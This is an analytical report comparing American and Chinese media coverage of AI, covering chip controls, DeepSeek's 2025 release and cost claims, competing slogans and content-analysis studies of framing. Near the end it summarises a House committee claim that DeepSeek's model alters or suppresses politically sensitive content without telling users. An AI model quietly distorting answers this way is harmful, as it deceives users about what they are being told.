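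Whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's depends on whether they are used to train a model or to run it. A chip that is good enough to run a model for customers may be much less suitable for training a leading one, which needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. If that is true, Chinese chipmakers can take a large share of the market at home without yet replacing Nvidia in training, the use that matters most to the laboratories.

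In Washington, supporters of tighter controls can use the same fact to argue that Chinese laboratories still depend on American chips, and opponents can use it to argue that the laboratories get the chips anyway. The release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025 set off a similar debate.

Chinese outlets that cover the chip business acknowledge these complications more readily than the ministries do. Caixin's summary describes companies "seizing market opportunities" that the controls created, while the foreign ministry says Washington is suppressing China's high-tech industries. Both can be true, since the same rule can hurt a Chinese AI laboratory and help a Chinese chipmaker. Even Hu, defending Huang in October, wrote that all of America's advantages in AI come from Nvidia. If so, China's chipmakers still have a lot of catching up to do, which is not the usual message of articles about self-reliance.

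### Export controls on American models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for anyone who wasn't a US national. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was disabling both models. The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities".

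The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so in practice it had to shut the models down for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains this in its summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the government had shown enormous power over frontier AI without any coherent legal framework for when to use it. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

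Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that the executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) concluded that the administration had nevertheless moved to create a licensing regime. Some American criticism concerned competition with China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could "hand Chinese rivals a victory".

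The order is a better example of what Chinese ministries call overstretching national security than most of the chip rules are. Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025, so the order took relatively little from them. It also cut off other foreign customers, including some in countries allied with the United States. The order strengthened the doubts about American AI that Chinese analysts had raised during the Pentagon dispute, because Washington had now forced two models offline without publishing its reasons.

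Anthropic was an awkward victim for a Chinese critic of export controls to cite, because it had lobbied for stricter controls on chips. The chip rules are at least public, so a company can read and challenge them. A Biden-era rule from January 2025 would also have set written controls on some model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power formally removed those model-weight controls from the regulations.

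## DeepSeek in 2025: one event told in two countries

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Hangzhou company with roots in quantitative investing, released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. A week later Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before. American and Chinese outlets then spent weeks explaining the same model and the same fall in Nvidia's share price, so it is easier than usual to see what each side's writers added.

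### From release to sell-off

The dates of the models come from DeepSeek (2026), which lists its releases on its website.

- On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, and published an estimate of what V3 had cost to train.
- On 20 January 2025 it released R1.
- On Sunday 26 January the American investor Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Fortune (2025) reproduced the post the next day.
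- On Monday 27 January the Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent. Nvidia fell almost 17 percent and lost $592.7 billion in value, according to the Reuters story in Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). DeepSeek's app had by then overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. That evening President Trump said DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.
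- On 17 February Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private technology companies in Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was there. So was Jack Ma of Alibaba, who had dropped out of public life after regulators halted a share offering by Alibaba's financial arm in 2020.
- In April the House Select Committee on China published a hostile report on DeepSeek.
- On 17 September Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1, which set off a second round of stories about cost.

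Calling R1 "as good as the best American model" was fair for mathematics but not for general knowledge. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, R1 scores 97.3 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 96.4 for OpenAI's o1. On a test of short factual questions, R1 scores 30.1 percent and o1 scores 47.0. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

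When Nvidia's shares fell, DeepSeek's cost estimate had been public for a month and R1 for a week, which the usual account of the sell-off doesn't easily explain. Attention had increased just before the fall, and Fortune (2025) reported that the hype around R1 had spiked over the weekend. Investors were probably reacting to one another and to the news, as well as to the technology. Writers in both countries later treated the fall as independent proof of DeepSeek's importance, but publicity had probably helped cause it.

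### The first month of stories

American stories on 27 January were mostly about money. *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia loses about $593 billion of value* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, Reuters) reported that investors feared for the dominance of companies like Nvidia. Fortune ran several articles that day, including McKenna's *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (2025), which called the fall a "brutal rout", and an AFP story published as *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025).

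Another Fortune story shifted from comparing companies to comparing countries. It reported that some people worried the United States was "actually behind China", then quoted Kathleen Brooks, research director at the broker XTB. But Brooks had said only what would follow "if China is catching up quickly", which doesn't support the worry that China was already ahead.

The Washington Times (2025) also wrote mainly about share prices, but a version of its story ran in a national-security newsletter called Threat Status. The Daily Beast targeted President Trump instead, with a headline that paired the rout with his promotion of Stargate, a $500 billion American AI project, a week earlier. AllSides, a site that compares news coverage by political leaning, found that outlets differed more in subject than in opinion. MarketWatch covered cyberattacks on DeepSeek, Fox Business covered the shares,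 and Wired covered the company's history.

Chinese commentary came later, partly because of the Lunar New Year holiday, which began on 28 January. *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) dates the first People's Daily opinion piece naming DeepSeek to 6 February, based on a search of the newspaper's website. The newspaper's small Italian edition had reported on 31 January that DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry.

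Chen (2025), a Caixin columnist, was more restrained in *What Insights Does DeepSeek Offer for China’s Economy?*, describing the fall in American shares as a middling crash and then setting the technology aside to discuss China's economy. Chen hoped DeepSeek would encourage Chinese companies to do basic research instead of always following others, which is also a criticism of what they had been doing. By late February, writers were linking DeepSeek to other causes. Global Times' *DeepSeek a tipping point for new scientific research paradigm* (2025) relied on a speech by Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, at a symposium that Alibaba helped organise.

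| Date | Writer and outlet | Cause given | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Carew and colleagues, Reuters | A cheap rival threatens Nvidia | None |
| 27 January | Fortune | DeepSeek can run on less advanced chips | Question the spending on Nvidia's best chips |
| 27 January | The Daily Beast | US sanctions made Chinese engineers economise | Question the sanctions |
| 11 February | Zhou Shuchun, China Daily | Openness and curiosity | Give up on containing China |
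| 15 February | Chen, Caixin | Original research | More basic research by Chinese companies |
| 18 February | People's Daily Online | The ability of the Chinese people | Keep innovating independently |

Many of these explanations, in both countries, mention American chip restrictions. The Daily Beast suggested that the restrictions had made DeepSeek efficient, while People's Daily Online argued that Chinese companies had broken through them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on how much AI progress depends on computing power, quotes Liang as saying, before this coverage began, that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If he was right, the restrictions were hurting DeepSeek even though writers in both countries used the company as evidence that the restrictions had failed.

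### "Sputnik moment"

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 frightened Americans who had assumed that their country led in technology. Andreessen's post quickly spread the comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik. Zakaria repeated it on 31 January in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*. A day later, the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* (2025) described the "Sputnik" moment as sending shock waves through Washington. Andreessen had a stake in the subject, since he invests in AI companies and, as The Daily Beast noted, was advising Trump.

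His post said "AI's Sputnik moment" without specifying whose moment it was, and headline writers applied the phrase to different countries. The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment* used it for the United States, the country that was shocked. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* used it for China, which had caused the shock.

People who accept the comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik are more likely to accept a large government programme in response, though Andreessen did not argue for one in his six words. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, recalls that President Eisenhower warned in 1958 that a lasting gap in space technology would threaten American security, and that the government founded NASA soon afterwards.

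Critics objected on several grounds. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, published in the British newspaper the Observer, Malik (2025) wrote that the Sputnik analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. RUSI's article called the claim that China was "leapfrogging" the United States alarmist. Engelsberg Ideas pointed to the difficulties China's AI companies still faced.

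Zakaria thought the episode was in some ways bigger than Sputnik, because a private Chinese company had done so well, so cheaply, in the most important technology of the future. But he also wrote that nobody knew exactly what the model had cost, how far DeepSeek had relied on American models or whether the Chinese government had secretly helped, and his claim that a private company did this cheaply depends on those facts.

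DeepSeek also gave its model away, which weakens the comparison with Sputnik. Microsoft soon offered R1 to customers on its own cloud service, something no American company could have done with the Soviet satellite. This difference matters in judging whether one country's gain was the other's loss.

### "National destiny"

The Chinese counterpart is 国运 (*guoyun*), "national destiny" or "the nation's fortunes". It is usually credited to Feng Ji, head of the video-game studio Game Science, who wrote on Weibo, also on 26 January, that DeepSeek might be an achievement on the level of national destiny. Both countries' slogans therefore came from businessmen rather than newspapers or officials. Chinese commentators soon listed DeepSeek and Game Science among the "six little dragons of Hangzhou", a group of young technology companies, so Feng's own studio shared in the praise.

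The phrase was still in use almost a year later, when Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai news magazine, quoted industry insiders as saying that DeepSeek's "national-destiny-level" influence was still underestimated. The magazine also reported that DeepSeek was the domestic word of 2025 in an annual survey of the Chinese language. To show the model's value, it cited the American consultancy Boston Consulting Group, which had calculated that DeepSeek's technology could cut financial institutions' operating costs by 35 percent if they adopted it fully. The article presented this forecast among DeepSeek's accomplishments, although full adoption is a large assumption.

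A "Sputnik moment" means that a country has fallen behind and must act, whereas "national destiny" implies that a country's rise is under way. Calling DeepSeek's success national destiny also gives 1.4 billion people credit for one company's engineering. The claim is hard to refute, because its supporters can treat a good model as confirmation and a disappointing one as a pause.

Party commentators were more careful than Feng. Lupano found that People's Daily Online described China as a "major country" (大国) now and reserved "strong country" (强国) for the future. She suggests that a goal still to be reached helps justify the party's continuing rule, which would give official writers a reason not to declare it achieved.

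### Where the $5.6 million came from

Most claims about DeepSeek's cheapness go back to one multiplication in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training V3 took 2,664,000 chip-hours for the main stage, 119,000 to let the model handle longer texts and 5,000 for final adjustments. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek assumed that its chip, Nvidia's H800, rents for $2 an hour:

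2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The company then said that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research or "ablation experiments", in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The sum also isn't what DeepSeek paid for hardware. The company used 2,048 H800s, which would cost far more to buy than to rent for two months.

DeepSeek was partly responsible for the misreading. Its paper's abstract puts full training at "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours", and the exclusion appears several pages later, in the introduction, where a reporter in a hurry would miss it.

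Reuters' story of 27 January repeated DeepSeek's claim to work "at a fraction of the cost" of existing services, without giving the sum or what it excluded in that sentence. Xinhua contrasted DeepSeek's cost with the "hundreds of millions, if not billions" that American companies typically invest, which compares the cost of one training run with that of whole investment programmes. Other writers compared the number of chips used. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* (2025) relays a report that DeepSeek had used 2,000 Nvidia chips where a leading American rival used 16,000, but the number of chips is a poor guide to cost unless one also knows how long they ran.

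The Chinese magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) was more careful about the cost, giving it as $5.58 million and adding in brackets that this excluded earlier research and development. But it then compared the figure with the more than $100 million it said OpenAI had spent on training GPT-4o, and named DeepSeek's chips as H100s. Export controls barred Nvidia from selling H100s to China, so the magazine had accidentally repeated the most serious accusation against DeepSeek in an article celebrating the company.

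The figure was probably accurate for what it measured. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computation it needs, and estimated about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. The formulas used sizes that DeepSeek itself had reported, so the check shows that the company's numbers are consistent with each other, but not that it reported everything.

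The fairest comparison is in chip-hours. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, on better chips, and performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3 or worse. DeepSeek therefore needed about an eleventh of the chip time, which is a large gain in efficiency regardless of what the company spent on research beforehand.

The reported cost of a final training run can leave out much of the computing used to develop a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly developed American model, cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of the single dollar figure that developers like to publish, and gives a timetable instead. For one step of adjusting their model, the Olmo developers tried four settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing a setting took almost 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of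 V3's final adjustments.

### The second cost story

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, gave reporters a chance to correct the record, but some made it worse. Its supplement put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. The same breakdown appears in the company's technical report: 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, 5,000 for preparing training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 an hour. The total excludes the cost of training V3, which DeepSeek had already done.

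Reuters' report, which CTV News published, does not mention what V3 cost. It compares the $294,000 with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. But DeepSeek's foundation model was V3, so the report compares the last stage of DeepSeek's work with the first and most expensive stage of OpenAI's. This makes the gap look about twenty times wider than DeepSeek's own figures would.

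Science and technology outlets explained the $294,000 figure properly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the figure and added in the next sentence that DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on the underlying model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted in the text that the figure excluded V3, and that estimates of V3's cost ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

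| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Turning V3 into R1, including R1-Zero | V3 itself and most research |
| $5.576 million | V3's final training run | Earlier research and experiments |
| About $5.9 million | Both of the above | Earlier research and experiments |
| Tens to hundreds of millions | Outsiders' estimates for the V3 project | Depends on the estimate |

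The exclusion was inconvenient for people on both sides. The smaller number suited Chinese writers who wanted to report a triumph, Americans who wanted to raise an alarm and investors who wanted a reason to sell. Its doubters were often just as selective, since they could quote the largest estimate for the whole project and ignore the elevenfold reduction in chip time.

### Chinese writers on American alarm

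Chinese outlets drew some of their best evidence from American reactions. The Italian edition of People's Daily cited unnamed analysts who attributed the fall in US shares to DeepSeek's "record results". On 5 February it called Nvidia's decision to offer DeepSeek's model on its platform a "strategic acknowledgement" of DeepSeek's skill. A simpler explanation is that Nvidia sells chips and benefits whichever model people run on them.

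In the scientific journal article *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (roughly, "Thoughts on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek"), the computer scientist Li (2025) cited the 17 percent fall in Nvidia's share price, then argued that DeepSeek had broken the "superstition" that vast computing power was the only way to develop AI. The fall shows that some investors doubted that belief for a day, but not whether they were right.

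Xinhua attributed the contrast with American spending to Andreessen, who had made the Sputnik comparison, and quoted him calling R1 "one of the most amazing breakthroughs" he had ever seen. For Xinhua's Chinese and foreign readers, what had been a warning to Americans became an endorsement of R1.

In the column *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, the China Daily researcher Zhou (2025) described the Sputnik label as not necessarily malicious but typical of a Western taste for drama. Zhou then quoted, with evident satisfaction, several more dramatic phrases that the column attributed to unnamed Western outlets, including that DeepSeek "shattered Western illusions of containing China" and "lifted the veil of secrecy shrouding AI". Nine days earlier, the Observer had published Malik's article under a headline about DeepSeek ripping away "AI's veil of mystique". If that was Zhou's source, Zhou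 used an article written to deny that this was a Sputnik moment as evidence of how deeply DeepSeek had shaken the West.

Zhou also cited "one Chinese economist" as saying that DeepSeek's success was about open-source models surpassing closed ones, not China surpassing the United States. AllSides reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said almost the same thing in January. The economist may have been repeating LeCun. Either way, China Daily presented an American company's argument for its own way of releasing models as a Chinese economist's modesty about DeepSeek's success.

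The column's other main source was DeepSeek's chatbot. Its response to a question about the Sputnik label included advice to stay calm and avoid "label-based narratives". Zhou conceded that the response was not the company's official view but gave it "symbolic weight" as a synthesis of online discussion. A chatbot's answer depends on its training and the question's wording, so it is poor evidence of what the Chinese public thinks.

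### American writers on China

It is harder to document American outlets quoting Chinese coverage. The alarm in the January stories came from American and British investors and analysts, and an American investor's post was enough to prompt it without the People's Daily. This doesn't fit a simple cycle in which American outlets quote Chinese celebration as proof of a threat and Chinese outlets then quote the American coverage.

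Few Chinese engineers were available to give reporters a more complex account. A reporter at Rest of World, a site that covers technology outside the West, told Columbia Journalism Review that attention is bad for a Chinese technology entrepreneur, and that people in the industry especially fear English-language media because whatever they say "becomes part of a US-China story". Liang largely disappeared from public view after January, according to the Reuters report in September.

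American politicians did use Chinese words as evidence, but the words came from DeepSeek's model, and the complaint was about censorship rather than boasting. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares R1's answers with those of an OpenAI model, summarizes the House committee's report of April 2025. According to that summary, the report argued that DeepSeek suppresses or alters politically sensitive content in line with party censorship without telling users, and amplifies narratives the party approves.

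By the summer the argument had moved to chips. In June US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the export controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both claims could be true if the company owned H100s but trained R1 on H800s. In September DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, another restricted type, and said it had used them for preparatory work on a smaller model. That doesn't establish whether it also had H100s, and owning A100s was legal if DeepSeek had bought them before October 2022.

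The two governments drew different lessons from DeepSeek's success. Xi invited Liang to the Great Hall of the People within a month of the release. Before three months had passed, the House committee was treating Liang's product as a tool of the Communist Party. The invitation made the committee's case a little easier to argue, though Liang could hardly have declined it.

### What researchers found in the coverage

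Lupano's article is the most careful study of how Chinese official media covered DeepSeek. She searched two sites for "DeepSeek" over about two months and collected 27 commentaries from People's Daily Online, totaling roughly 65,000 characters, and 15 articles from the Italian edition, totaling roughly 5,200 words. For the Chinese texts, she used software to find terms with high "keyness", or unusually frequent use compared with a large collection of ordinary Chinese web pages, and then read the passages containing them.

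The leading term in the Chinese set was "Chinese-style modernisation", closely followed by "non-state economy", neither of which is about AI. Only the first of the 27 commentaries discussed DeepSeek's engineering or staff even briefly. The rest mostly presented the company as one example of what China can do under the party's guidance, and urged entrepreneurs to serve national goals and share their wealth. They also emphasised DeepSeek's decision to publish its models, which they offered as proof that China wants to share technology rather than dominate it.

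The Italian articles used the language of war and often quoted admiring foreigners, while the Chinese commentaries were restrained. This is surprising, because one might expect state media to boast at home and sound modest abroad.

There are reasons to be cautious about both results:

- Xi met the technology founders on 17 February, in the middle of the period. A search for any commentary that names DeepSeek will bring in articles about that meeting, so the top terms may show what Xi had been talking about more than how the site saw DeepSeek.
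- The Chinese set contains only commentaries, while the Italian one includes news reports. A news report about a stock-market crash will contain phrases like "sharp decline" whoever writes it.
- Only two journalists regularly sign articles in the Italian edition. What looks like a policy towards foreign readers could partly be the style of two people.

The finding about individuals is more reliable, because both editions contained little coverage of Liang, regardless of genre. American and European reporters wrote a lot about him.

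Counts of mentions are less useful. Bulldog Reporter, a public-relations trade site, published a media-monitoring team's figure of about 70,000 mentions of DeepSeek worldwide, which shows that the story was big but not how outlets told it. The same article wrongly reported a catastrophic fall in OpenAI's shares, which did not trade on any stock market.

### The releases of 2026

DeepSeek published a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) focused on the official version's release date and prices, which would be higher for developers at busy hours. The larger model, V4 Pro, eventually came out on 13 August.

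Chinese technology writers had been waiting for DeepSeek's V4. On 19 July, iFeng's *DeepSeek V4“满血版”曝光了！最快明天发布* (2026) ("DeepSeek V4's full-power version revealed, release as early as tomorrow") raised the possibility that V4 would bring another "DeepSeek moment". By then, that phrase had replaced "Sputnik moment" as the term for such a shock. The article also relayed one developer's opinion that V4 probably couldn't beat Moonshot's new Kimi K3, and others' complaints that the Pro version was barely better than the cheap one.

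Its case for V4 rested on price. A million tokens of output from V4 Pro would cost $0.87, or $1.74 at busy hours, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Customers can check these prices, unlike the training costs that people argued about in 2025. But a low price doesn't prove a low cost if the developer is selling at a loss.

On the day DeepSeek officially released V4 Pro, India's Deccan Chronicle ran Reuters' story as *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). China Daily ran *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) in its business pages. Apart from the word "China's", either outlet could have used the other's headline. American alarm that summer had focused on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

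## What counting the frames shows about symmetry

American and Chinese writers used DeepSeek's success in opposite ways in 2025, but a few dozen stories are too few to show how common that pattern is in either country's press. Researchers measure this with content analysis, which means sorting a sample of texts into defined categories by fixed rules and counting the results. They have analyzed a good deal of AI news this way, but most recorded only which frame a story used and not which role it gave each country, which is needed to tell whether the two countries' coverage mirrors each other.

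### Frames and roles

US and Chinese coverage mirror each other only if each country's press presents its own country as the defender and the other as the rule-breaker. Stories that frame AI development as a race don't necessarily do this. A Chinese story can describe a race that American laboratories lead because they are better, and an American story can describe one that Washington is losing through its own mistakes.

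Suppose researchers collect 200 AI stories about Country B from Country A's press, and 200 about Country A from Country B's press. In each set, 80 stories use race framing, so the frame shares match at 40 percent. The researchers then record the roles in the 80 stories in each set.

| Roles in the race-framed stories (invented figures) | A's press | B's press |
|---|---|---|
| Own country defends itself, rival breaks the rules | 56 | 20 |
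| Own country breaks the rules | 12 | 0 |
| Rival sets the standard, own country learns | 4 | 52 |
| No clear roles | 8 | 8 |

In A's press, 70 percent of the race-framed stories accuse B. In B's press, only 25 percent accuse A, and most of the others treat A as a country to learn from. Someone who counted only the frames would miss this difference and report perfect symmetry.

The two presses can also reverse the roles but use the race frame at different rates. Suppose only 20 of B's 200 stories used race framing, and 14 of those presented B as the defender and A as the rule-breaker. The role shares would then match at 70 percent, but the hostile image would appear in 7 percent of B's stories and 28 percent of A's. A good study would therefore report how often each press uses the frame and, separately, which country it puts in each role.

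Roles are harder to code than frames because a story can quote an accusation without endorsing it. Coders also bring their own politics, and one who expects Chinese outlets to be aggressive may read aggression into a neutral sentence. Researchers could replace the countries' names with "X" and "Y" before coding, though a mention of DeepSeek or the Pentagon would still reveal which country was which.

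In some texts the frame is easy to identify. In November 2025 a CGTN commentary criticized David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI. Sacks had acknowledged DeepSeek's innovation and said that China was still several months behind, but the commentary accused him of placing Chinese progress within a "threat" narrative. It objected that such talk implicitly equates innovation with theft and ignores "empirical verification and legal due process". It presents China as the wronged party and the Americans as breaking the rules of fair argument.

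People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026) is harder to code. It uses cooperation framing when it calls AI a shared asset of humanity and urges the two countries to work together. It also dismisses talk of a "China AI threat" as hype, which presents China as unfairly accused. And it describes China as the world's largest holder of AI patents, the kind of ranking found in stories about a race. A coder who had to choose one frame for the whole article would miss most of this.

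### Counts from before 2025

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The match made the front page of the New York Times, and people in China, where the game began, followed it intensely. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening, perhaps because people in the two countries understand Go differently. But the threat in those stories was from a machine to people in general. An American-owned laboratory's program had beaten a South Korean, so neither press had much reason to make a villain of the other country. The AlphaGo coverage is therefore evidence of attitudes to machines, and very little can be learned from it about whether the two countries' media portray each other in similar ways.

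Martin (2019), a student dissertation on 29 New York Times articles, did examine roles. The articles presented China as a cheat, a threat and the winner of the race, which Martin connected to an older "China threat" discourse in American politics. The sample includes no Chinese newspaper, so it cannot show whether the two countries' portrayals of each other are symmetrical.

*Mainframes* (2020), a larger count by the Georgetown research centre CSET, covers more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. The researchers looked for a "competition" frame, which presents AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. They also recorded whether a writer used it to motivate a change, to explain the state of the world or to criticise the frame itself. This is useful because an article arguing that AI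 is not an arms race can contain the same words as one arguing that it is. Most uses were explanations. Motivation and critique were more common in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news, than in Reuters. Among foreign institutions, the French and Russian governments were most closely associated with motivational uses of the frame, and China's government did not feature.

A year later, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources, dated 2012 to 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI and searched them for four frames. "Competition" kept its earlier meaning. "Killer Robots" covered weapons that choose targets without human supervision, "World Without Work" covered mass job losses, and "Economic Gold Rush" covered the wealth that AI might create.

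| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Uses in the New York Times, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 105 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 79 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 7 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 121 |

Imbrie and colleagues concluded that outlets for general readers had converged on the competition frame, and warned that this could undermine international work on AI standards and safety. Their own figures are a reason to treat the conclusion carefully:

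- Only 2.6 percent of the AI articles used any of the four frames. Many of the others were financial reports or product announcements.
- Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for about 30 percent of the uses of the competition frame. Those texts are companies describing themselves, often against commercial rivals. The New York Times used the Killer Robots frame more often than the competition frame.
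- The search looked for AI within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "arms race". To check what it had missed, the researchers read 250 of the remaining articles and found six that should have counted. Six sounds like very few, but the same rate across some 122,000 remaining articles would mean about 2,900 misses, nearly as many as the 3,207 articles that the search found.
- The database did not include the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post.

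The count also provides little information about countries. Among the organisations named in articles with the competition frame, AI companies made up 36 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent. An article can discuss China without naming a Chinese ministry, so these figures understate the attention to foreign rivals. Still, a researcher studying the US-China race would first have to separate it from the race between Google and Amazon, which CSET left for future work.

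### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few studies directly compare AI news in the two countries. The largest, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), compares North America, China, India and the Middle East. It uses 12,924 English-language articles from 12 outlets, published from January 2022 to September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. Piper and Pearman took the other 4,000 from articles that their first search had caught but that were not about AI, and used them as a baseline for each region's general news.

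The researchers asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce that moral to a few keywords. A story about a hospital that adopted a faulty diagnostic program might yield "caution" and "accountability". The models also rated each story's tone as positive, neutral or negative. Human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant, although the two models agreed only weakly about which keywords were most common.

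North American stories leaned towards keywords such as scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while stories from the other three regions had more to do with progress, competitiveness and cooperation. About 33 percent of the North American AI articles were negative, against 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. But 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects were also negative, against 14.9 to 24.5 percent elsewhere. Piper and Pearman concluded that the cautious tone of North American AI news mostly reflects how journalists there write about everything.

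That explanation works less well for China than for the other regions. According to their regression coefficients, the Chinese sample had the lowest share of negative AI articles and, outside North America, the highest share of negative articles on other subjects. Its AI stories were about half as likely to be negative as its other stories, compared with about four-fifths as likely in North America.

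Cautionary morals were also less common in the Chinese sample than in the North American one. The odds that an AI article carried one were about 54 percent lower before adjusting for tone and about 35 percent lower among articles of similar tone. The difference between North America and the Middle East disappeared after the adjustment.

The baseline is flawed, however, because the prompts in the paper's appendix ask how a story represents AI, even though the baseline articles were selected for not being about AI. The caution category is also very broad. It includes the keyword "security", so a story arguing that Washington should keep its best chips from China could count as cautionary in the same way as a story about an unsafe model. Nobody coded the countries' roles, so the data could not confirm a mirror image even if there were one.

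*Pride and Patriotism* (Guo, Wang and Xia, 2026) comes closest to testing for one. It is a close reading of New York Times and China Daily coverage of the two countries' technological conflict, and it found that each newspaper treated the other country as an outsider, with frames "ranging from threat to theft". Both newspapers' accounts were strikingly political, although opinion writers tended to disguise this by dwelling on moral and social progress. This is good evidence that reversed roles exist in both newspapers. But a close reading can't show how common they are, and this one covered technology in general rather than AI specifically.

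Other recent work covers only one of the two countries' media. Yang and Zhang, in *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers*, examined how the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal reported nine Chinese science and technology topics from 2008 to 2024. They found widespread bias and more attention to the political, economic and social sides of the events than to the science. A matching study of Chinese newspapers would help interpret this finding, since reporters everywhere may write more about the politics of science than about the science itself. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared coverage of AI risks in six countries, including the United States but not China.

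*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports a 2024 content analysis of Chinese state-aligned media by Van Noort, who found consistent national pride and optimism and almost no framing of AI as a risk. This fits the gentle tone that Piper and Pearman found, but the pattern may have little to do with AI. *Between Nationalism and Globalism* (Huang and Liu, 2025) compared climate coverage in China Daily and the New York Times and found that the American newspaper favoured the risk frame there too. The New York Times also emphasised disputes over the risks, while China Daily presented more agreement about them and stressed global efforts to deal with them.

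### Where the portrayals match

US and Chinese coverage matches most closely when one government has just accused the other. This happened in both the distillation dispute of September 2026, when the accusers were American, and the H20 affair, when they were Chinese.

Part of this symmetry comes from the form of the story, because an accusation followed by a denial almost always reverses the roles, whoever is right. A researcher who samples only weeks with a dispute will therefore find more mirroring than one who samples ordinary weeks. The headlines about DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, had no aggressor in either press. Any fair estimate of how much the presses mirror each other would have to include such days in proportion to how often they occur.

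The hostile images also arose at different times. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each side described the other. American discourse turned adversarial in March 2018 and stayed that way, and Beijing's did the same in May 2019. Confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese posture afterwards, but Beijing's statements about its own strength, interests or national pride did not.

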